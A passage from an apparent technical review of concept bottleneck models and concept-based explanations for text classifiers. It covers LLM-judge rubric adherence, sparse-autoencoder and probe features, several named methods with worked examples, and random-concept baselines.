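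Correcting the concept scores then closes almost the whole gap. ChatGPT had proposed the concepts separately for each label, so every concept belongs to one label. During training, the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text's true label differs from the concept's label. For example, if "wooden acting" belongs to the negative label and a favourable review complains about wooden acting, the corrected score for that concept is zero even though the review contains the complaint.

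The label determines which corrected scores can be above zero, so a network must first predict the label to reproduce those scores. The accuracy gained from correction, about 3.6 points on average, is therefore poor evidence that the concepts predict the label. Accuracy without correction is the fairer measure, and it is clearly below the unrestricted model's on three datasets.

The 208 continuous scores used for a two-label task are also more than "a few concepts" in any ordinary sense. The penalty on the last layer's weights reduces how many concepts count towards a prediction, but those concepts still come from a list of 208.

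All of these scores date from 2023 and 2024. They measure how much performance a bottleneck loses relative to an unrestricted fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, which are small models by current standards. They are still a reasonable baseline for plain classification, where models of this family were competitive with much larger prompted ones in 2026.

### A search for a handful of questions

A fixed list of concepts can miss what matters, and a long list takes too much work to score. Feng, Kothari and colleagues therefore keep the list very short and change one item at a time. Their concepts are questions that a language model can answer from the text, such as whether a patient has a history of kidney disease.

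The procedure starts with the language model extracting short key phrases from every text and proposing a first set of questions. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Drop one question from the set.
2. On a random part of the data, such as half, find the key phrases that best predict the label given the remaining questions.
3. Show these phrases to the language model, ask it for replacement questions, and have it answer the replacements for every text.
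4. Use the rest of the data to decide whether to accept a replacement.

The last step is a version of the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution. With a single candidate, the chance of accepting it is

min(1, P(remaining labels | new set) / P(remaining labels | old set))

where both probabilities also take the first part of the data into account. A question that makes the remaining labels more probable always gets in. One that makes them half as probable gets in half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. The language model can propose foolish questions without doing lasting harm, since the labels decide which ones survive. Feng, Kothari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search concentrates on the sets that predict the label best.

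One of their tests used hospital notes with invented outcomes, generated by a logistic regression on five questions, such as whether the patient smoked or was unemployed. With 400 notes, the search predicted as well as a model that was given the five true questions. This is about as favorable a test as one could design, because the label was a function of a few concepts.

Real outcomes were much harder to predict. The models used four concepts from the doctors' notes and an existing risk score, based on laboratory values and similar records, to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. They were trained on 1,000 patients and tested on 500 new ones. Feng, Kothari and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

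| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian search | 0.64 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Concepts proposed once | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Concepts added in rounds to fix errors | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The existing risk score alone had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts from the search raised the AUC slightly, and the other two concept methods did not improve it. One of these, which adds concepts in rounds, follows the approach of Text Bottleneck Models. Feng, Kothari and colleagues say this method is weak because the language model can review only a few errors at a time and the method cannot revise concepts it has already added. With 500 test patients, the intervals overlap a good deal, so the ranking is tentative.

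The results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using only four concepts, because the readmission test didn't include an unrestricted language model trained on the same notes. The only comparison with an unrestricted model used bird photographs, where the search got 68.0 percent right and an image network got 66.4 percent. That difference is well within the margin of error, and there were so few photographs that the network could have overfit.

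Four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts looked, giving them 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from the other methods. However, the final prediction averages over several concept sets, so a reader has to look at more than four questions to follow it.

### Do a judge's criteria predict its verdict?

The results so far concern how well concepts predict true labels. Language-model judges let us study how well concepts predict a model's own answers. Developers use these judges to compare other models' answers because human raters are slow and expensive. A judge often receives a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and style, and it can score each criterion as well as give an overall verdict. The criteria are then the concepts, and the same model both scores them and gives the verdict we want to predict.

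Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measure how much of the judge's verdict its own criterion scores can explain, which they call schematic adherence. They test this on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, the judge compares one model's answer with a baseline answer. It scores correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They convert the five scores and the verdict to numbers from 1 to 5.

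A linear regression then predicts the verdict o from the five criterion scores:

o = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, for 20 terms in total. This lets it represent a judge that, for example, ignores style unless the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values of

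R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of o from its mean)

An R² of 1 means the criterion scores determine the verdict exactly, and an R² of 0 means they predict it no better than always guessing the average verdict.

| Judge | Linear R² | R² with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
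| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

"With reasoning" means the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The ranges come from repeating the test with a different group of models to compare.

R² measures the share of the variance in a judge's verdicts that the formula explains, so an R² of 0.74 doesn't mean 74 percent accuracy. Suppose a judge's verdicts have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. At an R² of 0.74, the typical prediction error is about 0.6 points. At 0.10 it is about 1.1 points, hardly better than always guessing the judge's average verdict. The squares and products add at most 0.04 to R² in any row, so a more complicated formula of this kind doesn't make the judges with low R² much more predictable.

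### Possible reasons for a low R²

Feuer and colleagues interpret low values as a failure to follow the rubric. They may be right, but some other explanations need to be ruled out first.

Under its instructions, the judge had to consider which criteria matter most for each question, so it might go by correctness on a mathematics problem and by style on a poem. If it followed correctness alone on half of the questions and style alone on the other half, and the two scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, a regression with one set of weights would get an R² of only 0.5, even though the judge's own criteria determined every verdict.

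This explanation probably accounts for little, because the criteria were strongly correlated. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs had a rank correlation above 0.93. If correctness and style in the imagined case correlate at 0.93, switching between them hardly matters and R² rises to about 0.97. Changing weights can't explain values like 0.10 or 0.29 unless the correlations are much lower across individual judgments.

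Randomness is a more plausible explanation. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair of answers, no set of concepts can predict the difference. Failures of the scoring program have a similar effect, since it records "no preference" when it can't find a verdict in the judge's output. The remaining possibility is that the verdict depends on something the rubric leaves out, such as the answer's formatting. R² alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

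In the follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure the bias of the same four judges as √(1 − R²) and use it to decide how strongly to adjust their scores. This formula counts everything the criteria leave unexplained as bias, whether it comes from a hidden preference or from chance. The result is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. They also ran each judge five times to estimate how much its scores vary from run to run.

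A high R² is also hard to interpret. The judge writes the criterion scores and then the verdict in a single answer, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.74 may partly reflect a tendency to stay consistent with what it has just written. When Feuer and colleagues had a judge score the criteria one at a time, the numbers changed considerably, although the ranking of the compared models stayed the same.

The correlations also make the individual weights hard to trust. When two criteria correlate at 0.93, the uncertainty of each weight is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were unrelated. The regression may therefore predict the verdict well without separating the contribution of correctness from that of style. The five criteria behave almost like a single score for general quality. Conciseness is a partial exception, but it had little influence on the judges' verdicts.

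The study's results also depend on the unit of analysis. Arena-Hard Auto normally combines the individual verdicts into a ranking of models, using a method similar to chess ratings. After that step, the criteria explain 99.8 percent of the variance. Feuer and colleagues think the ranking hides the judges' incoherence. Part of the rise comes from averaging, because random differences between verdicts cancel out over hundreds of questions. A ranking also has only one data point per model, which makes a close fit easier. Criteria that predict which model wins overall may still be of little use for predicting a particular verdict.

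### Concepts that a language model finds in the preferences

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) look for concepts in actual choices between answers, rather than in a rubric, which contains what its author thought should matter. They collected 800 pairs of answers in each of eight domains, including travel, food, law, software and safety. They then tried to predict which answer in a pair each of twelve "preference mechanisms" would choose. The mechanisms were human preference, nine language-model judges, and two reward models, which are networks that score answers for use in training other models.

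Gemini 1.5 Pro both proposed the concepts and scored the answers on them. Using half of the pairs, it suggested reasons one answer might have won, and the researchers merged duplicates. For the other half, it compared the two answers on each relevant concept and recorded +1 if the first did better, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. Six people checked a sample of these scores, and Gemini's were as good as or better than a human annotator's 85 percent of the time.

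The label predictor is a logistic regression whose weights have two parts:

weight in domain d = shared weight + adjustment for domain d

This lets "clarity" count everywhere and "concealment" count mainly in questions about safety. A penalty pushes most weights to zero. Training also requires the shared weights to predict reasonably well on their own, so that the model can be used on domains that were not in the training data.

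| What the regression predicts | Accuracy, known domains | Accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| Nine language-model judges | 78.2–85.0% | 78.1–83.4% |
| Two reward models | 69.6–69.7% | 68.9–69.1% |

Accuracy on human preference was low, but unrestricted models did no better. The best of them, eight prompted versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash voting on each pair, reached 66 percent, and a Llama model fine-tuned on the same data came close. Most of the human labels came from votes on Reddit and a similar site for programmers, and such votes depend on much besides the quality of the answer. Using only the concepts therefore lost almost no accuracy on these labels, though even the best model was not very accurate.

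The concept scores for a pair are the same whichever mechanism the regression is predicting, so the higher accuracy for judges must come from the verdicts. Judges may apply these concepts more consistently than people do. Language models may also have learned similar ideas of a good answer, which would help one model's scores predict another's verdicts. Accuracy was highest, at 85 percent, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also supplied the concept scores, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o came within two or three points, so any advantage from using the same model for both scores and verdicts was small.

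The influential concepts included "helpfulness" and "relevance". Saying that a judge prefers the more helpful answer is close to saying that it prefers the better answer, so a concept like this can raise accuracy without telling a reader much. Concepts such as "source reliability" and "recipe modification" are more informative.

A guessing rate of 50 percent is probably too low a baseline for such data. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), predictors that ignore the quality being judged still reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public collections. In a different comparison, Calderon and colleagues found that their regression matched each mechanism more often than any two mechanisms matched each other, so it had captured something specific to each mechanism beyond a general idea of a good answer.

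The weights are a compact way to compare judges. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight for the human labels, where clarity, authority and confidence had the most. Calderon and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers can't easily check answers and reward the ones that sound expert.

Such a comparison describes only the judge's inputs and outputs, since the regression uses no information from inside the judge. Calderon and colleagues say that the method is not causal.

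Calderon and colleagues tested whether a description of this kind can predict a judge's preferences among new answers. They prompted a model to write answers guided by the judge's four most heavily weighted concepts, then had the judge compare these with ordinary answers to the same questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the guided answers won 86 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Answers guided by four randomly chosen concepts won 65 percent. The advantage over random concepts was 10 to 21 percentage points for the two language-model judges and 11 to 14 for a reward model. The weights therefore identified instructions that make the judge more likely to prefer an answer, though an instruction to be clear and authoritative probably changes more in an answer than those two properties.

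Concepts read from the text can't predict every verdict. In 10 to 30 percent of cases, a judge changed its choice when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The answers' properties stayed the same, so a predictor that uses only those properties can't match both verdicts.

Wedgwood and colleagues later did a similar study of newer judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), but extracted the concepts from numerical representations of the answers instead of asking a model to name them. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer from their main dataset, because verdicts on those questions depend mostly on which response is right. Knowing that a response is "more formal" or "more detailed" is little help in telling whether a sum is correct, so a short list of such properties can't predict the judge's choice unless someone also checks the sum.

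## How well do concepts read from the model's activations predict the label?

Researchers can compute concept scores from the hidden states of the network that processes each text, instead of having a person or a second language model score it. A classifier that uses between ten and a hundred of these scores usually predicts the true label with an accuracy within about a percentage point of an unrestricted classifier's. These scores are harder to interpret than scores read from the text, because a direction or feature in the activations doesn't come with a reliable name.

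### From a hidden state to a concept score

The simplest method starts with texts in which somebody has marked whether the concept is present. A program runs each text through the network, records its hidden state, and averages the hidden states of the two groups separately. The difference between the averages is the concept's direction:

direction = average hidden state with the concept − average hidden state without it

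A new text's score is the dot product of its hidden state and this direction, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two reviews that complain about the service have the hidden states (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two that don't complain have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the direction is the difference between them, (2, 1). The four reviews score 9, 7, 4 and 2, so the median is 5.5. A new review with the hidden state (2, 2) scores 6, so a rule that uses the median as its cut-off counts the review as complaining about the service.

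A trained probe, such as a logistic regression, adjusts the direction until it separates the two groups as well as possible. The difference between the groups' averages is quicker to compute, but it includes everything else that differs between the groups. If customers who complain about the waiter also tend to dislike the food, the "service" direction will partly measure the food.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Its encoder turns a hidden state into the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

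rebuilt hidden state = constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately from a few active features. It has 64,512 features, of which at most 40 are active on any token (a word or part of a word). Each feature's score for a text is its highest strength on any token, so a 50-token article can have up to 2,000 non-zero scores.

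At this point the features have numbers but no names. The researchers select the features that help with the task and name only those, based on the inputs that activate them most. The search can therefore find concepts nobody thought of in advance, but a selected feature may not have a simple description.

### Ten directions that preserve the model's labels

HI-Concept, the method of Zhao and colleagues, also works without labelled concepts. It learns a small set of directions that together preserve a classifier's predictions. In BERT, it uses the hidden state that the classification head takes as input. It computes the dot product of this state with each direction, sets low scores to zero, and uses a small network to rebuild the hidden state from the remaining scores.

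Training balances four aims:

- The rebuilt hidden state should give the same label probabilities as the original.
- It should also be numerically close to the original.
- The directions should differ from one another and lie close to the hidden states of actual texts.
- Removing a direction should change the output substantially.

The first aim was essential. With ten directions, HI-Concept had a recovery accuracy (the share of labels that stay the same after the hidden state is rebuilt) of 99.90 percent on the news articles of AG News. Without the first aim, it fell to 68 percent, even though rebuilding the hidden state accurately was still an aim. Leaving out the last aim made almost no difference, with recovery accuracy at 99.92 percent.

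Zhao and colleagues tested sets of 3 to 100 directions, and recovery accuracy improved when they went from five directions to ten. Their appendix reports that the method failed to learn properly with 50 or 100, which conflicts with their general finding that larger sets recover more labels. The failure must come from the training, and larger sets could hardly have helped, because only 0.1 points were left to gain after ten directions.

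BERT's classification head reduces the hidden state to one number for each of the four AG News categories, and those four numbers are enough to recover every label. This makes it less surprising that ten scores are also enough, since continuous scores taken this close to the output may do little more than restate the categories. Zhao and colleagues found that most directions in the last layer corresponded to a single category. One had keywords such as "NBA", "football" and "Yankees", which makes it nearly the same as the label "Sports".

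Directions from earlier layers were less closely related to the categories. One from the ninth layer combined "government", "internet" and "baseball". Recovery accuracy was still close to 100 percent, but in those layers the method computes ten scores for every token instead of ten for the whole text. An article of average length therefore has more than 400 scores.

### Adding concepts until a direct path stops helping

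*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, a method that turns a fine-tuned classifier into a concept bottleneck model. The method starts with named concepts and searches for a short list that is sufficient to predict the label.

Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized open model, first lists the topics of each text, and a clustering program then merges similar topics. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". This takes only one query per text.

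Each candidate concept then gets a direction, computed as a difference of averages, and a rating:

rating = importance × identifiability

The program measures a concept's importance by estimating how much each number in the hidden state contributes to the classifier's output, then checking how closely these contributions line up with the concept's direction. Identifiability is how well the direction detects the concept, measured by the F1 score with the median score as the cut-off. F1 is high only if the detector finds most of the texts with the concept and raises few false alarms.

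This cut-off penalizes rare concepts because it always flags half of the texts. If a concept occurs in 10 percent of texts, at least four in five flagged texts are false positives, and F1 can't exceed 0.33 even if the direction ranks the texts perfectly. For a concept that occurs in half of the texts, F1 can reach 1. A rare concept may therefore get a low rating even if it determines the label whenever it occurs.

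The bottleneck starts with enough concepts that at least 99 percent of the training texts contain one or more of them. Each round then adds highly rated concepts from different groups of concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. After each round, the program compares a predictor that uses only the concept scores with one that also has a residual branch, a direct path from the hidden state to the label. When the concepts alone reach 95 percent of the accuracy achieved with the branch, the program stops adding concepts and removes the branch.

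The table gives the results for BERT. Ledgar is a set of contract clauses, and DBpedia is the set of encyclopedia entries from the previous section. The last column shows how well the bottleneck's scores match Gemma's yes/no answers about the concepts.

| Dataset | Original classifier | Bottleneck | Concepts | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 92.9 |
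| Ledgar | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 80.2 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 84.5 |

On AG News, twelve concepts did about as well as the 41 in a re-run of Tan and colleagues' method, which got 90.1 percent right. The medical abstracts are the exception, because the bottleneck passed the stopping test there but was six points less accurate than the original classifier. The test compares the bottleneck only with a version of itself that includes the residual branch, and both can be less accurate than the original. It also allows a relative loss of 5 percent, so a bottleneck can pass at 86.5 percent when the version with the residual branch is at 91 percent.

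High label accuracy doesn't require the scores to match the concepts' names. For the results in the table, Gemma answered a separate question for each pair of text and concept. When Bhan and colleagues instead used topic lists, which take less computation, on AG News, the concept F1 fell from 74.5 to 52.1, but label accuracy rose from 90.6 to 91.1 percent. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different concepts, but joint training does allow the scores to stop matching the concepts' names.

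### Selecting features by what remains unexplained

AnyBottle, a method by Stammer and colleagues, explains the output of a given classifier, the teacher, using concepts selected from a sparse autoencoder pretrained on general text. They adjust the autoencoder to the task before selecting concepts, so its features aren't completely independent of the task. In their main setting for text, the teacher is a small network trained on true labels that reads a frozen Gemma-2-2B's hidden state at the last token of the text.

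The search adds one feature per round:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs with a weighted sum of the features selected so far, plus a constant. The part of the outputs that the sum misses is the residual.
2. Take the texts with the largest residuals. In each, find the tokens that matter for the teacher's output but not for the current bottleneck's.
3. Shortlist the features that are most active on those tokens.
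4. Add the feature on the shortlist that best explains the residual, and retrain the bottleneck's linear predictor.

For a teacher with a single output, the score in step 4 is

score of a feature = |c · R| / ‖c‖

where c lists the feature's strengths on all texts, R lists the residuals, and ‖c‖ is the length of c. Dividing by the length prevents a feature from winning just because its strengths are large numbers.

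The next table gives an invented example with four restaurant reviews and three features.

| Review | Teacher's output | "Good food" | "Names a favourite dish" | "Friendly staff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, round 1 | | 2.12 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
| Score, round 2 | | 0 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Before the first round, the best fit is the average output, 2, so the residuals are 2, 1, −1 and −2. "Good food" has the highest score and is selected. The best fit is now 3.5 for reviews A and B and 0.5 for C and D, which leaves residuals of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The favourite-dish feature had the second-highest score in round 1, but it mostly repeats what "good food" already explains. "Friendly staff" therefore has the highest score in round 2, and the two selected features now reproduce the teacher's output exactly.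 Selecting the two features with the highest initial scores would have included the favourite dish instead of "friendly staff".

The search ends when no candidate helps enough, when progress stalls, or when the bottleneck is as accurate as the teacher. Stammer and colleagues then train a final linear predictor on the true labels. During training they randomly hide all features after a certain point in the list, so the predictor also learns to work with only the first few. It can then stop earlier in the list for easy texts than for hard ones.

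The method was tested on AG News and PubMed-20k. The PubMed-20k task is to classify a sentence from a medical abstract as background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies for the individual labels so that each label counts equally.

| Predictor | AG News | PubMed-20k |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, using the hidden state | 90.5% | 76.1% |
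| Linear probe on all features | 90.4% | 73.6% |
| Selected features | 90.4% (94 features) | 76.0% (100 features) |

The full probe used all 64,512 features in the dictionary, of which 31,477 were active on at least five AG News test articles. A probe using about 94 features was just as accurate. On PubMed-20k, the probe using selected features did better than the full probe, perhaps because the full probe has so many weights that it overfits.

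On AG News, the predictor needed about 64 features to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy. This number may be partly an artefact of the training settings, which list prefix lengths of 1, 2, 4 and further powers of two, so 64 was one of the few lengths the predictor was trained on.

CT-CBM needed only 12 concepts on AG News. It used a different language model, so this count isn't strictly comparable with AnyBottle's, but CT-CBM should need fewer concepts because it adjusts their scores to the label during training, while AnyBottle can only use the features in the dictionary. The number of concepts a method needs therefore depends heavily on how freely it can adjust their scores.

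### A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers

In another experiment, Stammer and colleagues used the language model's own answers as the teacher, without training it on the task. They gave Gemma-3-1B-it, a small model trained to follow instructions, a news article and asked whether "World", "Sports", "Business" or "Technology" fitted best. The teacher's output was the probability of each of these four words as the next word. They call this teacher "verb-clf", short for verbalizer classifier, because it expresses the label as a word.

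| Predictor | AG News | PubMed-20k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own answers | 69.7% | 27.9% |
| Linear probe on all features | 88.3% | 70.9% |
| Selected features | 70.5% (30 features) | 43.8% (23 features) |

On the AG News test articles, 9,710 of this model's features were active, and a linear probe on the features was 18.6 points more accurate than the model's answers. On PubMed-20k, where the model's answers were not much better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, the probe was 43 points more accurate. The activations therefore contain information about the true label that the answers don't reflect.

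The probe learned from labelled articles where this dataset draws the line between, for example, business and world news, while Gemma had only the four category names in the prompt. The prompt also used "Technology" for the category the dataset calls "Sci/Tech", so a story about a fossil might not seem to fit any of the options. The gap between the probe and Gemma's answers therefore doesn't show that Gemma worked out the right category and then failed to say it. An example or two in the prompt might have closed part of the gap.

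The result does show that predicting the true label can be very different from predicting the model's label. The probe's accuracy on AG News is 18.6 percentage points higher than Gemma's, so the two can give the same answer on at most 81.4 percent of articles. On PubMed-20k they can agree on at most 57 percent, counting each label equally. Reporting only the probe's 88.3 percent accuracy on the true labels would therefore overstate how well these features predict Gemma's answers.

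The 30 selected features come close to Gemma's accuracy on AG News. Stammer and colleagues report only the difference in accuracy for these experiments, so we don't know how often the features' predictions match Gemma's. They train the final predictor on true labels, so it doesn't directly imitate the teacher. They attribute the low accuracy of the selected features to the weak teacher, whose outputs guide the search. On AG News, the stopping rule may also contribute, since it lets the search end once the bottleneck is as accurate as the teacher.

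### Control tasks

The probe on Gemma-3-1B-it has 16,384 features and four labels, which gives it more than 65,000 weights, and a probe that large may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself.

They worked with properties of single words, such as part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it throughout the dataset. "Lobster" might always belong to class 3 and "waiter" to class 1. These labels mean nothing, so the language model can't have learned them. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Because the same words recur in the test texts, memorising also works there. The comparison gives the probe's selectivity:

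selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a small probe identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy and gets 65 percent on the control task, while a larger one gets 96 and 92 percent. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 30 for the small one. Its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations encode, since a probe that large can learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

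Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a 2018 language model, had low selectivity. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but much less selective.

Control tasks need some adaptation for whole texts. If every news article got its own random label, no probe could do better than guessing on new articles, so the control task would be uninformative. The random label has to depend on something that recurs, such as the article's first word. A short list of features also limits memorisation directly. With 94 features and four labels, the final predictor on AG News has fewer than 400 weights, although the search chose those features from a dictionary of 64,512.

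### Sparse autoencoder features and plain probes

In Stammer and colleagues' experiments, a probe on all of a sparse autoencoder's features predicted labels no better than the teacher, which reads Gemma-2-2B's hidden state. The probe was 0.1 points less accurate on AG News, well within the variation between runs, and 2.5 points less accurate on PubMed-20k. These results don't support the expectation that if a sparse autoencoder separates a network's concepts well, its features should predict labels better than the raw hidden state. The comparison isn't clean, because the teacher is a nonlinear network that reads only the last token, while the probe is linear but uses each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text.

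Direct comparisons reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes in settings where readable features should help, such as when training examples are few, labels are rare or data is mislabelled. Sparse autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting a given concept in a language model's activations. The simple difference of averages was among the best methods, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

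A plain probe is usually at least as good as a sparse autoencoder for predicting a known label or detecting a known concept. The autoencoder's advantage is that it suggests candidate concepts when nobody has a list. Wedgwood and colleagues used methods of this kind for that purpose in their study of language-model judges.

### How far the names can be trusted

Stammer and colleagues tested whether a reader can use a description of a text feature to predict which texts will activate it. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, described in one sentence the pattern in the texts that activated the feature most. Given only that sentence, the same model then rated how strongly it expected each of 20 new texts to activate the feature. Half of these texts activated it strongly, and half weakly or not at all. The score is the correlation between the ratings and the actual activation strengths, so a perfect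 description would score 1.

The features selected from Gemma-2-2B had an average correlation of 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k, which accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variance. A sample from the whole dictionary averaged lower, at 0.33 and 0.45. The features selected from Gemma-3-1B-it scored only 0.09 and 0.15, so their descriptions were almost useless for predicting where they would be active. Some of the shortfall may come from Qwen's limitations or from describing each feature in only one sentence.

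A feature's name can be too specific. In one of Stammer and colleagues' image experiments, an automated agent named a feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". The feature also responded to images of a gripped, handle-like part that probably belonged to a chainsaw, so it seems to detect handles on mechanical devices.

Concepts that start with a name can have the same problem. Bhan and colleagues changed "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a news article, which changed their bottleneck's label from "Business" to "Sci/Tech" and activated the concept "Security and identification methods". They present the example as a way to understand the change of label, but the edited words have nothing to do with security or identification. It seems more likely that the concept's score responds to technology in general.

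A person can at least check every name on a short list, which isn't feasible for 64,512 features. A stricter test would have readers score new articles on the descriptions of the 94 selected features, then predict the topic from those scores. Stammer and colleagues didn't do this, so their 90.4 percent is the accuracy of the features themselves. Predictions from the descriptions alone would probably be less accurate.

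## Would meaningless concepts predict the label as well?

Renaming the "service" score "noise" would not change the label predictor's accuracy. A high accuracy may therefore come from having enough numbers computed from the activations, whatever those numbers are supposed to mean. To test for this, researchers use a random baseline. They replace the concept scores with an equal number of random combinations of the activations, fit the same kind of label predictor, and compare the two accuracies. If the random combinations do as well, the accuracy is no evidence that the choice of concepts matters.

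Most of the experiments with this baseline use images. The mathematics behind it applies to the activations of any network, including a language model.

### What a random concept is

A random concept is a direction in the activations whose components are random, so it doesn't represent any property of the text. Its score is still the dot product of the hidden state and the direction.

In the example with two-number hidden states, the "service" direction was (2, 1), and a review with the hidden state (2, 2) scored 6. If the random directions are (1, −1) and (1, 2), the same review scores 0 on the first and 6 on the second. Neither score means anything, but their sum is the service score because (1, −1) + (1, 2) = (2, 1). Any direction in two dimensions is a weighted sum of the two random directions, as long as they don't lie on the same line. A label predictor fitted to the random scores can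 therefore find the weights it needs without being given the service direction.

### A bound on the error

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a short list of random combinations captures only part of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a limit on how much is lost. They start from a linear classifier that reads the hidden state z directly and outputs w · z + b. They then draw k random directions, with every number taken independently from a standard normal distribution, and ask how well a linear predictor on the k scores can reproduce that output. If z has d numbers, the expected squared error E(k) satisfies

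E(k) ≤ λ × ‖w‖² × (1 − k/d) when k < d

E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and λ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The theorem assumes that the activations vary at least a little in every direction. It also assumes that the predictor has the best possible weights, whereas in practice the weights are estimates from a limited number of texts.

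In the proof, the k random directions span a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. The predictor can reproduce the part of w inside this subspace but misses the part perpendicular to it. Because the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, it contains on average a share k/d of the squared length of w, so the predictor misses a share 1 − k/d. The resulting error is at most the missed squared length times the largest variance.

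The standard version of BERT has hidden states of 768 numbers. With 20 random combinations, the bound on the error is 1 − 20/768, or 97.4 percent, of its starting value. With 384 combinations, it is 50 percent, and with 768 the error is zero.

The 97.4 percent is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that twenty meaningless concepts would predict the label badly. The actual error equals the bound if the activations vary equally in all directions, and it can be far lower if they vary mainly in a few. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider the extreme case, where all activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then m random combinations are enough to reconstruct the activations exactly, and the network's own linear output layer gives the same answers from the reconstruction. If BERT's hidden states lay in a 15-dimensional subspace, 20 meaningless scores could match the model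 label on every text. This result would hardly change if the hidden states also varied very slightly in the remaining directions, but the theorem's assumption would then hold and the bound would still be 97.4 percent.

Activations may also lie near a curved surface. In that case, the number of random combinations needed to preserve the distances between texts grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. The label predictor may then have to be non-linear to use these combinations.

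### Why labels survive a large error

A classifier's label depends only on which of its outputs is largest. With two labels, it depends on the sign of the difference between the two outputs, and a rough estimate of that difference often has the correct sign.

Suppose a classifier outputs +2 for every positive text and −2 for every negative one, and both labels are equally common. Suppose also that the noise in the copy is normally distributed and that the activations vary equally in every direction, which makes the error equal the bound.

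| Random combinations, out of 768 | Variance of the output left unexplained | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.4% | 56% |
| 384 | 50% | 84% |
| 576 | 25% | 96% |
| 768 | 0% | 100% |

With 384 combinations, the copy averages +1 on positive texts with a standard deviation of 1, so it is above zero for 84 percent of them. With 576, a quarter of the variance is still missing, but only one label in 25 is wrong. Real activations are usually less evenly spread than in this example, so accuracy can rise with far fewer combinations.

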